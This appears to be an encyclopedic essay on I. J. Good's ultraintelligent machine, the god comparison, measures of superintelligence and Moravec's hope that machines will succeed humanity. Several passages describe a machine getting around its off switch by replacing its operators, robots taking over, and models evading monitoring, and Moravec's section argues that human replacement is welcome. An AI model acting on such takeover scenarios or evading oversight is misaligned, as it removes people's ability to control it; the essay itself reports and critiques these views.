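# Ultraintelligence, superintelligence and the comparison with a god

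## The ultraintelligent machine and the attributes of a god

An ultraintelligent machine is a hypothetical machine that far surpasses every human at every kind of intellectual work. The British statistician Irving John Good, who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, developed the idea in a few papers around 1960. Most writers now say "superintelligence" instead, which has several competing definitions. Good expected such a machine to design better machines, which would design better ones still, until human intelligence fell far behind. He called this process an intelligence explosion. He also compared such machines to gods more than once, and many writers on artificial intelligence have done the same since, some hopefully and some mockingly. The meaning of the comparison depends on what the machine could do and which god the speaker has in mind.

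### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than people and could design a better machine than the one they built. That machine could in turn design a still better one, and so on. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

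Others had come close to this idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann on machines that build machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler ones, but that above it the process can "become explosive". Good had used the word "explosion" in print by 1959.

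Good gave an earlier version of the argument, with more engineering in it, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 book chapter. He thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a human baby would then probably be possible at many times the expense, and a small percentage more would pay for "the baby Newton and better". People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The 1965 paper makes a similar argument about cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be poor value, but thought it "fairly probable" that double the money would get an ultraintelligent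 one.

The first step of this argument is fairly safe. If people built the machine at the limit of their skill, and the machine is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on itself. The later steps assume that the gains stay reasonably large. If each generation improved on the last by half as much as the one before, the improvements would never stop, but their total would never reach twice the first improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system's resistance to further improvement its recalcitrance, and in his model intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the recalcitrance. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, identifies low recalcitrance as one of the propositions that lead to the explosion. Good's version depends on it just as much, and the doubled budget is about all the support he offers. Twice the money would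 certainly buy a bigger machine, but it might not buy a much cleverer one.

In the 1962 chapter, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and in a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. The computer scientist Toby Walsh has been less confident. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) collects and answers his objections, which include diminishing returns, a possible physical upper bound on intelligence, and the question of why the human level should be a special threshold. Walsh also argues that a dog with a faster brain still would not play chess. The review replies that a machine might gain better ways of representing problems as well as more speed. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also distinguishes an explosion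 of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and Good's argument requires the latter.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) also raises a formal objection, setting out assumptions under which no machine can design one more intelligent than itself. It measures intelligence in ordinals, the numbers mathematicians use to count past infinity. A designer presumably knows its product's code and knows that the product is truthful. Given both, the designer can reach a larger ordinal than the product can, so it is more intelligent by this measure. If each machine designs the next, every machine therefore ranks below its maker. A descending sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, so the chain of machines must end too. The argument does not rule out a more intelligent machine if designers collaborate. The assumption about truthfulness probably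 leaves room for more exceptions. Good's machine was to be a large artificial neural network that learned from reward and correction much as a child does, and its designer might have no more proof that all its beliefs were true than a parent has about a child's.

The machine must also be willing to design its successor. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job, and he answers that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

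Good's most famous sentence ends with a condition. The machine is our last necessary invention provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the sentence usually leave the condition out. The condition is odd because people need the machine to tell them how to control it, and it will only do that if it is already docile. Good had written more directly in 1959 that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", an early statement of what researchers now call alignment, making a system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. By 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good was explaining that an off switch might not help because the machine could recommend its own operators,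 see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought the hope for a docile machine was misplaced. Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### A god from the machine

Good used religious vocabulary before the 1965 definition. In the 1962 chapter he imagined machines that made useful political and economic suggestions. If the suggestions were sensible, and if they came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", the world would have "an effective deus ex machina". The Latin phrase means "god from the machine" and refers to the crane that could swing an actor playing a god above the stage in Greek tragedy, where the god would resolve a plot that the human characters could not. Critics now use it, generally as a complaint,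 for a rescue that arrives from outside the story. Good's pun makes the machine itself the god, and "effective" suggests that this one would do some good. The boxes seem to be a joke about authority, since sound advice changes nothing unless people defer to it, and people defer to things that look important.

In the same chapter, Good expected the machines to exchange information so much faster than a human committee that it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one of them or several. He thought there should sooner or later be only one, an oracle under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably hold a summit by satellite and decide to merge, which Good called a possible route to world government. Later writers use the term "singleton" for a single decision-maker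 that can prevent any rival from arising. Good's oracle looks like an early version of this idea, though with unusually limited authority, since it answers to the United Nations.

The 1965 paper mentions a god again in a line adapted from Genesis: "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". Although the line sounds like a warning about pride out of context, it is mostly a remark about engineering, and the resemblance it describes is in the machine's parts. Good had just said that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely use artificial neural circuitry, with a design partly borrowed from the brain, and that nobody could guess the principles of the machines that came after. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that the machines would be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved". He valued one at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist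 John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world another author had estimated at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good added that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

Good later came to think it more likely that the machine would be bad for humanity. The 1965 paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award, Good supplied a biographical note in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant. In it Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". He then repeated his sentence about the deus ex machina, unchanged after more than thirty years,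 but the idea of a god in man's image was much less comforting after a prediction of extinction.

According to Barrat, Good called himself an atheist and joked that God sent him coincidences because he doubted. He took the parts he could use from the idea of a god, namely rescue, authority and a single voice, but they don't amount to a theology.

### Which god?

The god most English-speaking readers will think of is the God of classical theism, the account that Jewish, Christian and Muslim philosophers developed with a good deal of help from Plato and Aristotle. Its main attributes are these:

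- **All-knowing:** God knows everything that anyone could know.
- **All-powerful:** God can do anything that is possible at all.
- **Perfectly good:** God has no moral fault and could not be better.
- **Present everywhere:** no place is beyond God's knowledge or action.
- **Eternal:** God has no beginning or end and, for many classical writers, is outside time altogether.
- **Uncreated:** God depends on nothing else for existence.
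- **Simple:** God has no parts, so that God's knowledge and God's power are one and the same reality.
- **Unchanging:** God neither gains nor loses any real property.
- **Impassible:** God acts on the world, and nothing in the world acts on God.
- **Worthy of worship:** praise, gratitude and complete trust are the right response to God.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of God* traces the attributes that theists give God to a single idea, that the proper object of worship is so perfect that nothing greater is conceivable. People who share this idea still disagree about what it implies. The philosopher Charles Hartshorne argued that a perfect being would be maximally responsive to the sufferings of others, and so could not be impassible. Friedrich von Hügel, defending the older view that God is impassible, denied that God feels even sorrow.

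Other traditions differ far more. In Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, ultimate reality has no attributes, knows no objects and does nothing, so a machine that knew and did a great deal would hardly resemble it. Plato's demiurge is a good craftsman who shapes material that he did not create and that partly resists him. John Stuart Mill thought nature gave evidence of, at most, a being of enormous power and intelligence and some benevolence. The encyclopedia entry *God, Concepts of* expresses doubt that any one definition could cover every use of the word "god", since Romans worshipped dead emperors and the gods of the Epicureans left human lives alone.

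The meaning of "godlike" depends on which god is used for comparison. A sufficiently capable machine might come fairly close to Mill's deity. It could not match the God of Aquinas, because somebody built it. If deified emperors count as gods, a machine becomes a god when enough people treat it as one, regardless of its intelligence.

### Three things a speaker may mean

Even when it is clear which god is meant, the comparison has at least three readings. A speaker may mean literally that the machine would be a god, with a god's attributes, and that people would owe it what they owe a god. The speaker may instead intend a functional comparison, in which the machine would stand to us as a god would in some respect, such as knowledge or power, without being divine. Or the speaker may use "godlike" as a figure of speech to convey awe or dread, without making any particular claim about the machine.

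Each reading calls for a different reply. If the claim is literal, one can fairly object that the machine has an inventor and a start date. That objection doesn't apply to a functional comparison, because the speaker never said the machine was uncreated. One should instead ask which respect the speaker means and what evidence there is that the machine would have it. A figure of speech is hard to refute, though one can ask whether the feeling it expresses is warranted. Good's "deus ex machina" is best taken as a functional comparison that is also a joke. In his line about fear, respect and love, he predicts how people would feel about the machines but leaves open whether the feelings would be deserved.

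In practice people mix the readings, and a speaker who has defended the modest one may go on to draw conclusions from the ambitious one. The philosopher Paul Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, distinguishes analogy, which is usually understood to list similarities explicitly and precisely, from metaphor, which suggests them in an evocative and open-ended way. "The machine would know more than any person, as God is said to" is an analogy that a listener can check point by point. "We are building a god" is a metaphor, and the listener has to decide which of God's attributes the machine is supposed to share.

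### When an analogy supports a conclusion

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse worked out a way to do that checking, using some terms borrowed from Keynes. The properties that two things share are the positive analogy, and those on which they are known to differ are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers properties of the familiar thing that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with billiard balls and gas molecules. Both have mass, only the balls have colour, and whether the two behave alike in certain collisions may be an open question. An argument from analogy takes a property from the neutral analogy and proposes, based on the known similarities, that the second thing has it too.

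Applied to the God of classical theism and Good's machine, the method gives something like this:

| God of classical theism | Good's machine | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Surpasses every human intellect | Does so by definition | Positive |
| Uncreated | People build it | Negative |
| Outside time and unchanging | Has a first day, and may redesign itself | Negative |
| Perfectly good | The definition leaves this open | Neutral |
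| Rules over human affairs | The definition leaves this open | Neutral |

The interesting claims about machine gods are nearly all in the last two rows. Can the first row support them?

Counting similarities will not settle the comparison, because their relevance matters more than their number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" behaves formally just like "is congruent with", but swans of one colour gathering in groups gives no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. Hesse therefore asked for observable similarities between the two cases, a causal link in the familiar case between the shared properties and the one being inferred, and no known essential difference between the cases.

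Critics think these conditions too strict, with some reason. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electrical fluid of the laboratory, from its colour to its crooked path. He inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and asked for the experiment to be made. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one, but the inference was still good. Bartha's own proposal is looser. It requires some clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the properties in the familiar case, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new one. Ignorance also weakens an analogy. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Mill thought this argument weak because nobody knew enough about the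 planets to say what else mattered.

The comparison with God does badly by either standard. Nobody can inspect God, the familiar side of the analogy, and believers disagree about God's attributes. Hesse herself expected problems in extending her account to religious analogies. The connection between the attributes is a larger difficulty. In classical theism, God is good, knowing and powerful because God is perfect, so the goodness does not come from the intelligence. Good's definition requires only that the machine surpass people, which is far short of perfection. Without perfection, the theology gives no reason to infer goodness, or rule over human affairs, from great intelligence.

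The functional comparison with a god can still be made, as long as it remains a comparison and each claimed resemblance has its own evidence. Vinge's comparison of humans with rabbits is a better basis for arguing that intelligence brings power, because researchers can study both species and ask how much of the human advantage comes from intelligence and how much from language, hands or numbers.

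## How superintelligence is defined and measured

Most definitions of superintelligence, like Good's, compare the machine with people. This comparison sets a minimum but no maximum, so the term covers both a machine slightly better than the best person at everything and a machine whose thoughts nobody could follow. Some researchers have instead defined the most intelligent agent possible. Others have divided the range into levels, or looked for a single number that engineers can measure in any model. All these approaches measure some kind of performance, so they can capture only some of a god's attributes.

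### Better than people

Later writers probably borrow Nick Bostrom's definition more than any other. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". The words "virtually all" exclude chess programs, which outperform humans only at chess. The definition doesn't specify how far an intellect must surpass humans to "greatly" exceed them.

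Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 900 years of thinking in an eight-hour day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

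A very fast mind of ordinary quality would be unlike the God of classical theism, who is outside time and never has to work anything out. Such a mind might reach Newton's results in a morning, but it would still reason one step at a time and could get stuck where Newton did.

The collective form is even further from a god. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our technology for communication and coordination and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 such people would be alive on MegaEarth at once. Bostrom counts its civilisation as a collective superintelligence, although nobody there is cleverer than the cleverest people on Earth. Classical theists hold that God has no parts, whereas MegaEarth is made up of separate people and institutions that may well disagree. A company that ran enough copies of a merely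 competent AI system might also meet the definition.

Bostrom was stricter about groups in an earlier paper, from 1998. He did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do badly at some things that any person can do. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

People who call a machine "godlike" usually have the quality form in mind. It is the hardest form to describe because it may involve mental abilities that humans lack entirely, as other animals lack complex language, and we could hardly list them in advance. Bostrom also argued that each form could eventually build the other two. If he is right, a large group of ordinary minds might one day build something much more godlike than the group itself.

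### The highest possible score

IQ, the obvious measure of "greatly", is a rank within a population. Testers fit the population's scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. Among eight billion people, the curve places only about one above 195, so an IQ of 6,000 would mean very little.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for an absolute measure of intelligence that would apply equally to a person, a fly or a computer program. They described intelligence as an agent's ability to do well in a wide range of environments. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best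 policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. An intelligent player will also notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

Their measure adds up the agent's success across environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
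- Σ means that the terms are added together, one for every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
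- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3. Their weights would be 2^(−1) = 0.5 and 2^(−3) = 0.125. Three agents might score as follows:

| Agent | V in the simple environment | V in the complex environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |

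The best possible score here is 0.625. Agent A comes first although it fails completely in the complex environment, because the simple environment counts four times as much. Complexity in this sense also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter point out that an environment could be enormously complex and still give the full reward whatever the agent did.

Which of two agents has the higher total reward can depend on how long they are measured. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in each cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has earned 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead afterwards. Which agent is better therefore depends on how much the distant future counts. Legg and Hutter avoid a separate setting for this by admitting only environments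 in which the total reward can never exceed 1, so that the relative weight of early and late rewards is built into each environment.

They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the fifth, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is about decisions made with missing data, endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force because, when several hypotheses fit the data, preferring the simplest adds an assumption about the world, and the measure gives high scores to agents that make that assumption.

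A more technical problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, even an unintelligent one, some choice of language gives it a score very close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is subjective, although it was meant to be absolute.

Once the language is fixed, no agent can have a higher universal intelligence than AIXI, which Hutter had designed some years before. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI is about as close as computer science gets to the theologians' idea of a being so perfect that nothing greater is conceivable, although "greater" here refers only to expected total reward.

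Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones those are. Hutter also described a reduced version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Even with a limit of 100 bits, about the size of a dozen letters, it would have around 10³⁰ programs to check for every action. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe that measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it. They estimated it by testing agents on a random sample of programs.

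AIXI would not be all-knowing either, because it has to bet on the evidence it has, even though it makes the best possible bet. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player will be saying yes, without knowing that the stranger shoots anyone who says it in round thirteen. AIXI would very probably be shot, while a less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

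### Levels

Graded definitions are more practical. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI with the range of human abilities. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper also classes systems as narrow or general. It rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a superhuman narrow system, and the ChatGPT of the time as an emerging general one. A system that was both general and superhuman would be an artificial superintelligence.

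Morris and colleagues suggested that such a system might have skills that people lack altogether, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, talking with animals, or making high-quality predictions from large amounts of data, which they called "oracular" abilities.

A scale based on human percentiles cannot go above 100. It puts a machine that narrowly beats the best person at every task at the same top level as one that beats the best person by a factor of a million, so it cannot distinguish between machines beyond the point where comparisons with gods usually begin.

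Later papers have mostly refined the part of the scale below that point. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, each worth 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, with almost nothing for long-term memory storage. A full score means only that the system matches the adult in all ten areas. For superintelligence, the paper uses Bostrom's wording. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also lists ten abilities, and proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults. This produces a profile instead of one overall level, which suits systems that are very good at some things and poor at others, but the standard is still human performance.

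### Definitions in bills and public statements

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence by three conditions. The system can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it has at least the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

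The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025 that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, has a much higher threshold than the bill. It describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A machine that equals a competent professional at most kinds of work and can rewrite its own code would probably be a superintelligence under the bill, but clearly not under the letter. Many researchers would call it AGI. The bill's third condition also excludes a machine far cleverer than anyone if it cannot alter itself, even though that machine would meet Bostrom's definition.

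Companies have tended to be vaguer. OpenAI had already defined AGI by the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work when it wrote in 2023 of systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Together, these descriptions make superintelligence a much higher level of an ability measured roughly by the jobs a system can do.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter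 than people AI can get*, quotes the company's description of perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" and notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it,

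perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

This equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities, and a lower value is better. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. Their product is 1/512, whose cube root is 1/8, so the perplexity is 8. This is the same uncertainty, on average, as in a choice among eight equally likely options.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the company's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, which looks small for such a large change in ability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining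 loss*, found that across 13 OpenAI models the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the figures measure how well the models predict programs and might be different for novels.

Pachocki's case for perplexity and Legg and Hutter's measure both relate intelligence to compression. A program that predicts a text well can also compress it, because likely passages need only short codes. In Legg and Hutter's measure, K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of the environment μ. In both cases, intelligence consists largely of finding patterns that allow a shorter description of the data. Perplexity has a great advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure because an engineer can calculate it in an afternoon.

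Perplexity is a poor measure of how far a machine exceeds people, because its formula includes no comparison with human performance. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next token than GPT-3 Ada, a small model that nobody considered a superintelligence. Perplexity gives a clearer test of omniscience, because a being that always knew the next token would give it a probability of 1 every time and have a perplexity of exactly 1. A machine that has only the preceding text cannot reach that figure, because some of what people write next is unpredictable from what they have already written, and nobody knows how low its perplexity could go.

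A model can also have low perplexity and still give a wrong answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves, for a common type of language model, that if the model predicts any one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity and still makes a mistake. For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of nine tokens in a correct ten-token answer, but only 0.3 to the remaining token, where it prefers a wrong digit. Its perplexity is about 1.14. A second model that gives 0.6 to every correct token gets the whole answer right, but has a worse perplexity of about 1.67.

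Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The main objection to a limit on loss is that loss describes a model only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and this gives it much of its skill at science and programming. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. A Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), adds a more damaging case. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but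 scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's perplexity worse without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. One such token in the test text makes the product of the probabilities zero and the perplexity infinite, so the measure would rank the model as the least capable of all. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but might not catch a subtle change to the training data or to the way the model divides text into tokens.

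The third objection is that if only pretraining has a limit, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI had already conceded part of this. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki's own list of difficulties included advances outside pretraining and the problem of comparing different laboratories' figures. They still think a limit on perplexity would be worth having as one measure among several, which seems reasonable as a way to slow development. But perplexity fails as a definition of superintelligence, because it puts o3 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its capacity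 to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Unlike perplexity, the capacity to evade monitoring is at least a relation between the machine and the people watching it.

### What the definitions leave out

None of these definitions of superintelligence includes goodness. This is clearest in universal intelligence, where V counts reward and ignores what the reward is for. If one environment rewards an agent for curing patients and an equally complex one rewards it for poisoning them, equal success in either adds the same amount to Υ. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, treats intelligence and morality as separate traits, so proving that a machine is intelligent would not settle whether it is moral. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, tried to add goodness to the definition by proposing "humanist superintelligence",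 meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people.

These definitions and measures also leave out consciousness. Bostrom's 1998 paper explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would have any experiences. Υ depends only on what an agent does, and perplexity only on the probabilities a model gives, so a conscious machine and an unconscious one could have identical scores. Believers who pray generally assume that someone is aware of their prayers, and no score on any of these scales would show that a machine has such awareness.

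No definition that a real machine could meet requires it to know everything. Fox argues that even the most intelligent machine must obey the laws of physics and cannot compute what is uncomputable. Definitions that compare machines with people set the bar much lower than those limits, at what people know and do, so a machine could know more physics than every living physicist and still be ignorant of most of physics.

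## The view that machines will become gods and that this is welcome

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who helped to found the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, thought people should want superintelligence even if it replaced them. He gave the fullest version of the view that machines with godlike powers would be a good outcome, and had worked out most of it by 1978. Hugo de Garis, Ray Kurzweil and Anthony Levandowski have held versions of the same hope, though they disagree about how much harm it would involve.

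### From the kitchen to the asteroids

Moravec spent the 1970s trying to get a robot across a room. According to Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile in Wired, he had one by 1979 that succeeded three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. He blamed slow computers. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that imitating the human retina takes a billion calculations a second, and that imitating the whole brain takes ten trillion, which would require ten thousand of the leading supercomputers of the time. Average computers fell short of people at perception and movement by a factor of about a million. But machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate computers would close the gap in forty years.

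He expected general-purpose robots to develop in stages. The first would follow rigid programs and have "the brain power of a reptile, and the personality of a washing machine". If one banged its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef, it would keep banging it. A later model would learn. Each step in its program would have alternatives, such as chopping with its right or left hand, each with a number for its desirability. A collision would lower the numbers of the choices that had just led to it, and a finished task would raise them, so after enough collisions the robot would change hands. The next model would have a software simulation of the kitchen, where it could make such mistakes many times before it started cooking. Finally, engineers would join this simulation to the reasoning programs that other researchers had been perfecting separately, and the combination would have most human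 abilities.

Language models learned to reason before robots could do housework reliably. Moravec had expected the reverse, although he had pointed out that reasoning is much easier for machines than seeing and moving.

Moravec expected robots to do every job better than people by about 2040. People would then live on taxes paid by automated companies, and retirement could begin at birth. Industry would meanwhile move into space, because machines need no air and tolerate radiation. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) compared the forty billion dollars it cost to put people on the Moon with the one billion it cost to land machines on Mars. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) concluded that people in a space colony would become "a parasitic drag" and that colonies with fewer of them would grow faster. For example, if an all-machine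 colony doubled every year and a mixed colony of the same starting size doubled every two years, the all-machine colony would be about a thousand times larger after twenty years, without any fighting.

In the version Moravec gave Platt, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research robots unsupervised in space. He called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The robots compete for matter and sunlight. They seldom fight, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat the pieces. They win by thinking better, so they make themselves smaller and turn the material they save into more brain, until they operate at a subatomic scale and almost all their activity is thought. A sphere of this thinking matter, surrounded by a shell of robots, expands towards Earth.

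Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". In 1991 he had imagined a gentler outcome, in which Earth would become a nature preserve that the machines would subsidise from space while they took the rest of the universe.

### Children of the mind

Moravec called these machines our children because he thought people have two kinds of heredity. Genes pass from parent to child in DNA, and culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and lately machines. Moravec argued that culture already contains far more information than the genes and changes much faster. Once robots were fully intelligent, culture could live without a human body. Unlike conquerors, who usually bring their own culture, these machines would have learned ours, including our goals and values, so on Moravec's account they would inherit most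 of what we are.

Moravec also thought that people had little to lose. Everyone dies anyway, he argued, and whatever immortality we have is in our children and our culture, so we should be glad to see the culture grow strong. He thought halting technology would be worse, because a country that did so would lose to its rivals, and a species that did so would eventually meet a virus, an asteroid or an exploding sun that it couldn't deal with. Since larger disasters are rarer, he reasoned, a culture that grows quickly enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

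The mathematics behind that phrase is sound. If a civilisation runs a 10 per cent risk of destruction every century, its chance of lasting fifty centuries is about half of one per cent, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If growth halves the risk each century, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on, the chance of lasting forever is about 81 per cent. But the assumption that growth lowers the risk is doubtful. Growth can also create new dangers, and most people would count being replaced by machines as one of them.

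For "the egomaniacs among us" who wanted to go along in person, Moravec proposed an operation in which a robot surgeon examines about a hundred neurons in a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates them. The patient presses a button to switch between the cells and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the cells and moves on to the next clump, until the whole mind is running on a computer. The mind can then think a thousand times faster, keep spare copies of itself, or travel to the Moon by radio.

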